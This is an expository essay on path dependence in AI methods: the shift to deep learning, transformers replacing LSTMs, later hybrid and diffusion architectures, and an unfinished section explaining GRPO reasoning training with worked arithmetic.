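Vision researchers needed less than a year to switch to deep learning, and the Oxford and Amsterdam groups roughly halved their error rates. By comparison, a typist needed more than 100 hours to switch to Dvorak's keyboard, for a gain of perhaps 5 per cent. The gain in vision was large enough that an expert in hand-designed features would lose more by keeping them than by switching to deep learning.

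The competitions also made the gain hard to dispute. Every team used the same photographs and was scored the same way, so a specialist who thought Fisher vectors were better could not blame differences in either. QWERTY's users never had such a good test for comparing keyboard layouts.

Published code made it easier to switch to neural translation. The Edinburgh team released its translation software, Nematus, soon after its win in 2016, and Systran built its 2017 entry on another free program, OpenNMT. Nematus's users included Philipp Koehn, who had led the development of Moses, the standard phrase-based software. Researchers could also still use much of what they already knew, including how to prepare data and run a fair experiment.

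Developers could adopt neural networks without waiting for others to do the same. A laboratory could enter one in a competition where every other team used hand-designed features, and being the only one did not put it at a disadvantage. Google could replace its translation system without asking its users to learn anything, because they still typed in one language and read the result in another. In speech recognition, a network could replace the Gaussian mixture while the rest of the recogniser stayed the same, so engineers could adopt the new method one part at a time.

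Four of the five conditions for a QWERTY-style argument were therefore missing or weak. The gap was large, rivals were improving quickly, researchers did not need to match one another, and there were cheap ways to change gradually. Specialists did have skills that lost some of their value, but they could replace them in months. (The competition results may make this look easier than it was, because researchers who failed to adapt would simply have stopped entering.)

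However, the competitions rewarded performance only on the tasks they measured. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that neural systems did badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. When they trained a neural system and a phrase-based system on medical documents and tested both on legal ones, the neural system scored 3.9 on BLEU and the phrase-based system scored 10.2. The neural system's mistakes were also harder to spot. Given a German sentence meaning "Look around you", a neural system trained on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", which is fluent English but wrong. The phrase-based systems tended to leave difficult words in German, so a reader could see that something had failed.

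Koehn and Knowles also point out that neural translators are much harder to interpret, because the reasons for their word choices lie in huge tables of numbers. Translation services adopted them anyway. A field can therefore switch very quickly to a more accurate method while accepting a drawback that its benchmarks do not measure. Many people who worry about lock-in have such drawbacks in mind, so rapid turnover on a benchmark does little to reassure them.

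### What survived from the old pipelines

The parts of the old systems disappeared at different rates. In vision, Fisher vectors kept performing well in the ImageNet competition until 2014. The Amsterdam team that won the 2013 contest for finding every object in a photograph still used hand-designed colour descriptors and added a neural network only to rescore the results.

Speech recognition kept more of its older methods. The systems of 2012 still used hidden Markov models and separate language models, and many recognisers kept both for years afterwards. Neural networks were replacing Gaussian mixtures, but training them still required an existing Gaussian-mixture system to label which sound belonged to which moment of a recording. Hinton and colleagues report that a more accurate Gaussian-mixture system produced a more accurate network.

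Grammatical labels still slightly improved neural translation systems in 2016. Even in 2018, developers could improve a strong neural translator slightly by combining it with a phrase-based system that scored more than ten BLEU points lower.

The tests and data lasted longer than most of the methods. Teams that had dropped SIFT were still competing on ImageNet in 2017, and translation researchers were still using BLEU and the WMT news articles in 2018, although Popescu-Belis says it was unclear how much a small rise in BLEU mattered to a reader. Researchers needed the same tests and data to compare old and new methods, so in this case a shared standard made it easier to change methods.

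### The long neglect of neural networks

Researchers had tried neural networks for translation and speech recognition decades before the fast changes that followed 2012. The first neural translator in Sennrich's timeline in *NMT* dates from 1987 and had a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words. Researchers proposed neural translation again in the late 1990s, according to *From Feature to Paradigm* (2018), but until 2013 they mostly used networks as components of statistical systems. Speech researchers had some success with simple networks in the early 1990s and then went back to improving Gaussian mixtures.

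Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe a "multi-decade neglect" of neural networks. They think the field sidelined neural networks for reasons that turned out to be misguided, and they mention gatekeeping against unpopular lines of research. If they are right, the years after 2012 ended a lock-in that had lasted for decades. A measure of how easily AI changes methods would then be misleading if it started at AlexNet's victory.

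Another possibility is that neural networks weren't good enough before. Hinton and colleagues, who could have blamed neglect, say instead that neither the hardware nor the training methods of the early 1990s could cope with deep networks and large amounts of data. Koehn and Knowles showed how much the amount of data can matter by training English-to-Spanish systems on different fractions of the same collection of text. With about 400,000 words, the neural system scored 1.6 on BLEU and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural system moved ahead at around 15 million words, and with the full 386 million it led by 31.1 to 28.4. A researcher with a small collection of text, or a computer too slow for a large one, would have had good reason to prefer the older method.

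More researchers might have overcome some of the obstacles sooner. When deep networks began to succeed in speech, researchers believed the networks needed an elaborate preliminary stage of training. They soon found that a network could start from random weights and do much better than expected, if they chose the size of those weights carefully and had plenty of labelled speech. This choice did not require a faster computer. Meanwhile, researchers had put a huge amount of work into making Gaussian mixtures faster and more accurate. This resembles Arthur's story about steam and petrol cars.

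A lack of data and computing power probably explains most of the delay in vision, since a neural network won the ImageNet competition only two years after it began. Neglect of neural networks may well have added some years, but it is hard to say how many.

The early speech networks are also this history's closest parallel to the keyboard case. They had some advantages over Gaussian mixtures, but Hinton and colleagues say these were too small to challenge the mixtures seriously. Engineers kept the mixtures and fed the networks' outputs into them as extra features. They switched to neural networks two decades later, when the networks were making up to a third fewer errors. Researchers in all three fields moved quickly once the new method was far ahead, but in speech a small lead had not been enough, even though neural networks had much more room to improve.

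## Why transformers replaced recurrent networks

A new architecture began to displace recurrent networks soon after they had displaced phrase-based translation. In September 2016, Le and Schuster announced the launch of Google's recurrent translator in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*. Nine months later, another team, mostly at Google, published the transformer, which used no recurrence.

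By then recurrent networks were already in commercial use. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) describes a chip that Google designed to run neural networks. It lists six applications that made up 95 per cent of the chip's work. Two of them used long short-term memory (LSTM), the most popular kind of recurrent network, and one of those was part of Google Translate.

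### How an LSTM reads a text

A language program first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. A recurrent network takes the tokens in order. After each one it updates its hidden state, another list of numbers that summarises the text so far:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, h_t is the hidden state after the network reads that token, and f is a computation that uses the same weights at every position.

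A simple recurrent network tends to lose early information, because each update overwrites part of the summary. An LSTM adds a separate memory and controls it with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates afresh at each token. In one common version, each number c in the memory changes like this:

c_t = g_t × c_{t−1} + (1 − g_t) × z_t

Here g_t is the gate and z_t is the new content from the latest token. Suppose a memory value of 0.8 records that the subject of a sentence is plural. If the new content from the next token is 0.1 and the gate is 0.9, the value becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, so the memory keeps most of the information. A second gate controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state.

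To calculate its gates at the 100th token, an LSTM needs the hidden state after the 99th, which depends on the one after the 98th, and so on back to the start. Any model has to work in order when it writes text, because it can't use a word it hasn't chosen yet, but an LSTM also has to work in order during training, when the whole text already exists. This leaves much of a graphics chip's capacity unused, because the chip can do thousands of multiplications at once. Training on many texts in parallel uses some of that capacity, but the chip runs out of memory when the texts are long.

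Some sequences of steps can be combined into a single step. Doubling a number and adding 3, then doubling the result and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 4 and adding 7, so a chip can merge such steps in pairs without knowing the starting number. An LSTM applies curved functions to its numbers at every step, and those steps don't merge into anything so simple.

### How attention works

Attention lets each token draw information directly from other tokens. Recurrent translation models already used it to draw information from the source sentence while producing the translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and used attention alone to carry information between positions.

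For each token, the network calculates a query and a key, which it uses to judge how relevant one token is to another, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables of every token's query, key and value, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. QKᵀ scores each query against each key by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

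This example uses the words "Mary hurt herself", with made-up numbers and d_k = 4. The query for "herself" is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "Mary", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "hurt" and (1, −1, 1, −1) for "herself".

1. Comparing the query with the three keys gives scores of 4, 2 and 0.
2. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0.
3. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to each of these powers, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their total. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
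4. If the values are 10, 1 and 1, the result is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 1, or about 7.

"Herself" therefore takes most of its new information from "Mary". The results for the other two words don't depend on this one, so a chip can calculate all three at once. Attention ignores word order, so the transformer adds numbers to each token that mark its position. It also stacks several layers of attention and other computations. The layers run in order, but a longer text does not need more of them.

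The table compares one layer of each kind, for a text of n tokens with d numbers representing each token.

| | Recurrent layer | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that have to run in order | n | 1 |
| Approximate amount of arithmetic | n × d² | n² × d |
| Steps for information to get from the first token to the last | n | 1 |

The smaller version of the original transformer represented each token as a vector of length d = 512. Its attention needed roughly a tenth as much arithmetic as recurrence would on a 50-token sentence, the same amount at 512 tokens, and ten times as much at 5,120 tokens. The amount of arithmetic attention needs on long sequences is one reason some later models have partly brought back recurrence.

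### The first results

Vaswani and colleagues tested two sizes of transformer on standard translation tasks. The table compares them with Google's recurrent system, both as a single model and as an ensemble that combines several models' predictions. Computation is in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training computation | English–French BLEU | Training computation |
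|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 23 | 39.92 | 140 |
| Ensemble of the same | 26.30 | 180 | 41.16 | 1,100 |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Big transformer | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

The small transformer trained in 12 hours on eight graphics chips, and the big one took three and a half days. The small one beat every earlier English–German system, including an ensemble that had used 23 times as much computation. The French results are less clear-cut. The small transformer scored below the recurrent system, and the paper's text gives the big one's score as 41.0, which would put it slightly behind the best ensembles.

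Part of the improvement came from better training techniques, which could also help a recurrent network. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) rebuilt Google's LSTM translator with several of these techniques and scored 28.49 in German and 41.00 in French. Their big transformer scored 27.94 and 40.73. But for German, the LSTM took 40 hours to train on 32 chips and the transformer took 48 hours on 16, so the LSTM used about two-thirds more chip time. Even so, a translation company in 2018 could reasonably have kept its recurrent network and improved it.

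The transformer's advantages were clearer in large training runs and on long texts. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reported training a big transformer in 85 minutes on 16 machines, with a BLEU score of 29.3 for English-to-German translation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones.

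### How quickly users switched

Google's records of what its AI chips ran give the best dates for the change. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) provides the figures up to 2022, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) provides the 2026 figures.

| Date | Work counted | Recurrent networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
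| July 2016 | Running models | 29% | 0 |
| April 2019 | Training and running | 21% | 21% |
| February 2020 | Running models | 29% | 28% |
| October 2022 | Training | 2% | 57% |
| 2026 | Work on training chips | under 0.5% | 74% |

Transformers reached a fifth of the work within two years of the first paper on them. Recurrent networks still had as large a share of the work of running models in early 2020 as in 2016. Their share fell suddenly by 2022, partly because the 2022 figure counts training instead of running models, and a company can stop training a kind of model while its existing products still use it.

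As in speech recognition, engineers could replace the recurrent networks in Google Translate one part at a time. In June 2020, Caswell and Liang announced in *Recent Advances in Google Translate* that the system now used a transformer to process the source sentence but still used a recurrent network to generate the translation. A transformer would not have generated significantly better translations, and the recurrent network was much faster in use.

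### An advantage that grows with scale

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed for the same performance. If an LSTM needs 1,000 units of computation to reach a certain score and a transformer needs 125, the gain is 8.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gain stays the same as training runs grow. They trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million weights and transformers of up to 29 million to predict the next token of web text. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the token that comes next. No model can reach zero loss because text is partly unpredictable, and they estimated the minimum at 1.9.

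The loss above that floor followed a simple rule for both architectures:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^−α

C is the training computation, and A and α are constants for each architecture. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much computation removes 19 per cent of the transformer's excess loss and 14 per cent of the LSTM's. This difference compounds. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. On these curves, this ratio roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation.

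Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to much larger training runs. They estimated a gain of about 77 at the scale of 2017. For 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 from all the improvements they counted, made up of three factors:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer.
- 3.7 from rebalancing model size and data. Guidance from 2020 had put most of any extra computation into bigger models, and research in 2022 found that the amount of training text should grow equally fast.
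- 2.6 from the other changes, such as new ways of keeping numbers in a stable range.

Because the factors multiply, their shares are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the total, and the switch and the rebalancing together account for 88 per cent.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger transformers would show efficiency rising by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, even if nobody improved the transformer. Rapid efficiency gains can therefore come from a single old replacement whose benefits grow with budgets, so they don't show that developers keep replacing their methods.

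### How far to trust the estimate

The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain because the largest training runs it covers used more than 10,000 times as much computation as the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at the small scale they measured, the figure ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer's growing lead within the experiments is much better supported.

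The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had only one layer, although a two-layer version did worse in the same tests. Its training could trace a token's effect over only 32 positions, compared with 128 for the transformer. Few researchers have studied how best to enlarge an LSTM, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap.

The gain of 77 is also hard to reconcile with the translation results. Chen and colleagues' improved translator, which had 14 LSTM layers plus attention, matched the big transformer with slightly less arithmetic per sentence. The 77 is probably best understood as the gain over a plain LSTM on general text, and the gain over the best recurrent networks of 2018 may have been far smaller.

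Recent work suggests that the main weakness of recurrent networks was step-by-step training, more than recurrence itself. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a simplified LSTM in parallel. The method starts with a guess for the hidden state at every position, then corrects all the guesses together. Each correction consists of steps that can be merged in pairs, so a chip can compute it in parallel, and three rounds were enough. With 7 billion weights, the LSTM had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 9.16, against 9.55 for a transformer, though the transformer did better on some tests of reasoning. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM had lower loss than standard transformers for the same amount of computation, in models of up to 7 billion weights. Sepp Hochreiter, a co-author of that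 paper, co-invented the LSTM, so the group has a stake in the result.

Both designs make the outcome look more path dependent, but they differ from the LSTMs of 2017, so they don't show that developers chose wrongly then. Transformers suited the available chips and, like petrol cars in Arthur's example, attracted most of the engineering effort. Recurrent networks might have remained competitive if they had received as much.

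### Why the installed base gave way

An advantage that grows with scale can outweigh the benefits of an installed base. Suppose a company trains a transformer for $1 million. A rival using LSTMs would have to spend $7.9 million to match it at a gain of 7.9, and $352 million at a gain of 352. The cost of rewriting software and retraining engineers does not rise in the same way, so at some point switching becomes cheaper than staying. The Dvorak keyboard's small advantage, by contrast, has stayed about the same for decades.

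However, replacements on this scale may be rare. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and the four improvements together gave a gain of only 1.33× at small scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws heavily on their study, suggests that changes to the core learning method since 2018 have added perhaps another factor of ten.

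Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, may be an exception. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a fixed gain of 2 for these models, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimated gains of 7 and 20 and found that the gain grows with scale. Even so, these models are usually modified transformers, so developers could adopt them without giving up the architecture. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also left out reasoning training and everything else introduced after 2023.

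A successor to the transformer might be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method with a huge advantage in the largest training runs may look no better than the existing one in a small test, or even worse. Forethought argues that more computation eventually makes such an advantage obvious, so that even a badly built transformer would now clearly beat an LSTM. But a university group may be unable to afford a large test, and a company that can afford one may be reluctant to risk the money on an idea that did poorly in small tests.

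## How model architectures have changed since the transformer

No architecture has yet displaced the transformer the way it displaced recurrent networks, but developers have changed a great deal inside it, and some have brought recurrence back. These changes could be the start of another turnover or fixes to a design that will remain in use.

### Cutting the cost of a transformer

A standard transformer uses all its weights on every token, so a bigger model needs more computation per token. Attention also compares so many pairs of tokens that long texts require a lot of computation. While generating an answer, the model keeps the keys and values of every earlier token in a cache, which grows with each new token.

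Mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic per token. In each layer of a transformer, a large block of other computations follows the attention step. A mixture-of-experts model splits this block into many smaller ones, called experts, and a small learned router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them, about 4 per cent, on any one token. It still needs enough memory to hold all the weights. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and ten of them use mixture of experts.

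Other changes shrink the cache. An attention layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and in the original design each head has its own keys and values. If 32 heads share eight sets of keys and values, the cache shrinks to a quarter of its size. Some models instead compress the keys and values into a shorter list of numbers and store that.

Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons by letting each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. Some layers use a sliding window of the most recent tokens. Others compute a quick preliminary score for each earlier token, then apply ordinary attention to those with the highest scores. With 100,000 earlier tokens and a limit of 2,000, the main attention step makes a fiftieth as many comparisons, but the layer can't use a relevant token that scored too low to be selected.

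Linear attention does away with the list of earlier tokens. Ordinary attention needs every key separately because of the softmax step. Without softmax, a layer can multiply each key by its value and add up the results as it goes. For "Mary hurt herself", with the same made-up keys and values as before, the total is

10 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + 1 × (1, 1, 0, 0) + 1 × (1, −1, 1, −1) = (12, 10, 11, 9)

Applying the query for "herself", (1, 1, 1, 1), to this total gives 12 + 10 + 11 + 9 = 42. Scoring the three words separately gives the same answer, 4 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 42. The layer therefore has to keep only four numbers, and it would still have to keep only four after a million words. (Real values are lists, so the layer keeps a table, but the table's size is just as fixed.)

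This is a recurrent network, with the running total as its hidden state. Its updates, unlike an LSTM's, are simple enough for a chip to merge in pairs, so the network can train on a whole text in parallel. Newer versions can also fade or correct old content. State-space layers, such as those in Mamba, are similar but are derived from the equations engineers use for systems that change over time.

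However, the total mixes the words together, so the layer can't recover any one of them exactly. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests that adding more linear layers may not make up for this. Its proof concerns a task in which each lookup determines the next, and the network has to do them all without writing out intermediate steps. Three layers of full attention can do a version of this task that one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 linear layers cannot. The proof applies only to texts far longer than any real one, so it doesn't show how much the difference matters in practice.

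### How much memory a hybrid saves

A hybrid architecture combines different ways of using earlier text. One common design repeats a group of four layers, three with linear attention and one with full attention. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs*, give the memory figures for a small model of this kind, Qwen3.5-2B. A full-attention layer needs 1 MiB (about a million bytes) for every 512 tokens, while a linear layer needs 1 MiB however long the text is. For a text of T tokens, the memory in MiB is therefore

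- four full-attention layers: 4 × T/512
- three linear layers and one full-attention layer: 3 + T/512

| Tokens | Four full-attention layers (MiB) | Three linear and one full (MiB) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 11 | 66% |
| 32,768 | 256 | 67 | 74% |
| 262,144 | 2,048 | 515 | 75% |

Zhang and colleagues' figures stop at 4,096 tokens, and the last two rows assume the same pattern continues. The saving can never reach 75 per cent, because the remaining full-attention layer still has a growing cache. That layer also takes up much of the running time in long texts. In *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs without Retraining*, Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026) limited such layers to a selection of earlier tokens, which made one hybrid generate text up to 2.2 times as fast at 256,000 tokens.

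Less arithmetic doesn't always make a model faster. On a Huawei chip for small devices, Zhang and colleagues found that a linear layer did 8.7 times fewer multiplications than a full-attention layer on a 4,096-token prompt but took three times as long. The existing software suited graphics chips, and on this chip it spent more than half its time moving data to and from main memory. Existing chips and software can thus give an established architecture an advantage. That advantage was weak here, since about 13,000 lines of new code made whole requests run up to twice as fast.

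### What developers have released

Tan and colleagues also listed 59 releases from 14 model families between 2022 and September 2026, and found enough detail to classify 58 of them. They count a model as a hybrid if different parts of it use earlier text in different ways, so a model that mixes sliding-window and full attention qualifies even without recurrence. The last column below is a count from their list.

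| Period | Releases classified | Hybrids | Hybrids with recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 (36%) | 6 |
| 2026, to September | 27 | 17 (63%) | 9 |

Six of the nine recurrent hybrids in 2026 are versions of Qwen, made by Alibaba, where Tan and colleagues work. Counted by family instead of by release, recurrence has spread much less widely than mixing kinds of attention. Of the 12 families with a classified release in 2024–2025, five had a hybrid and three had recurrent layers. In 2026, nine of 12 had a hybrid and four had recurrent layers.

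Several companies have changed the type of attention they use from one release to the next, so they were not locked in to the types they dropped. MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers in 2025, returned to full attention in every layer in its M2 model, and then combined full and sparse attention in M3. MiniCPM moved from sparse attention to a mixture of linear and sparse attention in February 2026, and its September release uses full attention in every layer. Qwen moved from full attention to mostly linear layers. DeepSeek first compressed its keys and values, then added sparse attention, and later began mixing several kinds of attention.

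All eleven leading open-weight models can still retrieve individual earlier tokens. Five of them use linear attention, and in each of those, about one layer in four retrieves these tokens. Another, K2-Horizon, has full attention in every layer. None of the 58 classified releases is wholly recurrent.

Tan and colleagues chose the releases themselves and did not try to cover every model or weight them by popularity. They also relied on published descriptions, so GPT, Claude and Gemini are missing, because their makers disclose little about how they work. Batista and colleagues report that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has full attention in 18 of its 36 layers, which is a small hint about GPT's design. The inventory is good evidence of what open-weight developers are trying, but almost no evidence about the strongest models.

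### Converting a trained transformer

A developer can turn an existing transformer into a hybrid without training a new model from scratch. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this in four steps.

1. They copied the weights that calculate queries, keys and values from each attention layer into a new linear layer.
2. They trained the linear layers on 100 million tokens so that the internal states matched those of the original model.
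3. They trained the whole network on 600 million tokens to give the same next-token probabilities as the original, a process called distillation.
4. They put back one original attention layer at a time, repeated the brief training, and measured how much closer the model came to the original. They kept full attention where it helped most and distilled the resulting hybrid once more.

The hybrids lost some ability to find details in long texts. On RULER, a test of this ability, a model with 7 billion weights scored 0.94 before conversion. It scored 0.86 with full attention in a quarter of its layers and 0.91 with full attention in a third. A model with 1.5 billion weights fell much further, from 0.87 to 0.54 with a quarter and 0.70 with a third. Developers who test only short questions could miss this loss, because models with 3 billion weights and just one full-attention layer did almost as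 well as the originals on short common-sense questions.

Choosing which layers to keep used to take most of the training. Li and colleagues put this step at 5 to 6 billion tokens for their method, though Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, put it at 20 billion for the same method. Lan's group cut this to 20 million tokens by giving every layer an adjustable blend of the two kinds of attention and tuning all the blends together. A later version, in Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, chose the layers in under four hours on one graphics chip, for models of up to 8 billion weights. For comparison, pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, typically uses trillions of tokens.

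Like the rotary converter in electricity supply, these methods lower the cost of changing architecture, because the developer keeps most of what the original training produced. But they are still unproven on the largest models. Batista and colleagues list seven conversion methods, and developers had used only one, LoLCATs, on a model with more than 8 billion weights. That model had 405 billion, but the only long-text test of LoLCATs was on a model with 8 billion. The smaller model failed to find a password in 8,000 tokens unless its conversion had included training on that task. Another method, Jet-Nemotron, took 600 billion tokens and over 18,000 chip-hours to produce a model with 2 billion weights.

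Conversion also favours the transformer's close relatives. It works well with linear attention because linear attention layers, like the transformer's own, use queries, keys and values. An architecture with nothing equivalent would have no obvious place to put the old weights, so its developers would probably have to pretrain again. Like the imperfect converters that Farrell and Saloner studied, cheap conversion to similar architectures might reduce the pressure to make a bigger change.

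### Text diffusion and other would-be successors

According to *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026), language models are still "by and large" autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time. Text diffusion models, whose main attraction is speed, instead start with a block of blanks or noise and fill in or refine many tokens at once over several rounds.

Google released an experimental diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) says the model can write up to four times as fast. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) says it works on blocks of 256 tokens and produces about 1,500 tokens a second on one graphics chip. Google made it by converting its Gemma 4 model, using less than 10 per cent as many training tokens as the original needed. The converted model can still write one token at a time, only slightly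 worse than the original.

The most capable diffusion model on the market is Mercury 3, which Inception released in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports 1,068 tokens a second and better benchmark results than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two models built for speed. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, places it level with OpenAI's and Anthropic's low- and mid-tier models. It is a serious commercial product, but some way behind the most capable models available.

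Diffusion language models need more computation to train than autoregressive ones. An earlier study estimated that they need 16 times as much. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check this figure in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, and got 17.8 with a similar test. That test scored the diffusion models as if they filled in blanks in a random order, which they don't do in use. Scoring them in their usual order reduced the figure to 12.8. Newer designs reduced it to 7.8 with blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 with blocks of four. However, blocks of four give up much of the speed, because the model can write at most four tokens at once.

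Diffusion's disadvantage seems to change little with the training budget, unlike the LSTM's. For diffusion in blocks of 32, the loss falls at almost the same rate as for ordinary models, with exponents of 0.0624 and 0.0618. If that continues in much larger training runs, developers will have to decide whether diffusion's speed is worth a fairly constant disadvantage.

Ordinary models can also use diffusion. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) describes Uno, which adds a small set of diffusion weights to an existing model. These weights draw several tokens at once from the original model's probabilities, so the model writes up to three times as fast with no loss of quality. An Uno model with 8 billion weights beat Mercury 2 and DiffusionGemma, which has about 25 billion, on every test of tool use, coding and long texts that Liu reports. Mercury 3 came out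 the following month.

The methods competing to succeed the transformer also replace one another. Most text diffusion models work directly with tokens, an approach that had largely replaced an older one using continuous numbers, but Dieleman reports that the older approach is now returning to use. Purely recurrent models have remained much smaller than hybrids. The largest that Batista and colleagues list has 14 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for the largest hybrid.

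### Replacement or modification

One way to classify architectural changes is by how much developers have to give up. A change replaces an architecture if the new model works without the old one's defining mechanism and developers can reuse little of a trained old model to build it. A change modifies the architecture if the mechanism remains and developers can adapt the old weights for a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch. The transformer's defining mechanism is attention that lets one token draw directly on others.

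| Change | Is the old mechanism still there? | Can developers reuse a trained old model? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network to transformer | No | No, they trained transformers from scratch | Replacement |
| Transformer to hybrid with linear layers | Yes, often in a quarter of layers | Yes, with some loss on long texts | Modification |
| Transformer to text diffusion | Yes | Yes, as with DiffusionGemma | Modification |
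| Transformer to wholly recurrent network | No | Partly, with a larger loss on long texts | Close to replacement, but no leading open-weight model has done it |

Text diffusion is the most debatable case. It replaces the way a model generates text, and anyone concerned mainly with generation could reasonably call it a new method. But the models Wang and colleagues trained are transformers, so its success would not end the transformer's dominance.

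Modifying an architecture can also be a step towards replacing it. Google Translate was still partly recurrent in 2020, and two years later recurrent networks had nearly disappeared from Google's training work. Today's hybrids would be following the same course if the share of layers that can retrieve earlier tokens were falling towards zero, but so far it isn't. MiniMax used full attention in one layer in eight in January 2025 and later returned to using it in every layer. Qwen's recurrent hybrids have kept retrieval in one layer in four since September 2025. A leading model trained from scratch without any retrieval layers would be strong evidence of a replacement.

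The changes since 2017 show that developers are free to alter how attention works, but they are weak evidence that developers could easily abandon the transformer. They may even make a switch less likely. Suppose a rival design is four times as fast as a transformer, and an add-on like Uno then makes the transformer three times as fast. The rival goes from being 300 per cent faster to about 33 per cent faster, which may no longer be enough to justify a new round of pretraining.

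## How reasoning training arrived and spread

The best-known recent change in how developers train models is reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching correct answers after working through a problem. OpenAI released a model trained this way in September 2024, and by the end of 2025 its main competitors had done the same.

Before then, developers usually turned a pretrained model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They showed it good answers, many written by people, then rewarded it for the kinds of answers people preferred. Reasoning training mainly needs problems whose answers a program can check.

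### How the method works

The clearest early account is DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. It picks each token partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program scores them. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem it runs the code on a set of tests.
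3. The algorithm compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that solutions with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

The third step gives each solution an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. Correct solutions score 1 and wrong ones score 0, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

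In the fourth step, the algorithm tries to increase the group's average of

(new probability of the solution / old probability) × advantage

Before the weights change, every ratio is 1 and the average is zero. If new weights made each correct solution 10 per cent more likely and each wrong one 5 per cent less likely, the average would rise to (2 × 1.73 × 1.1 − 6 × 0.58 × 0.95)/8, or about 0.06. The algorithm finds such weights by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which makes many small changes to the weights in whatever direction raises the average. GRPO also limits how much changing any one probability can raise the average, and it penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself.

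The advantages depend on how many of the eight solutions are correct.

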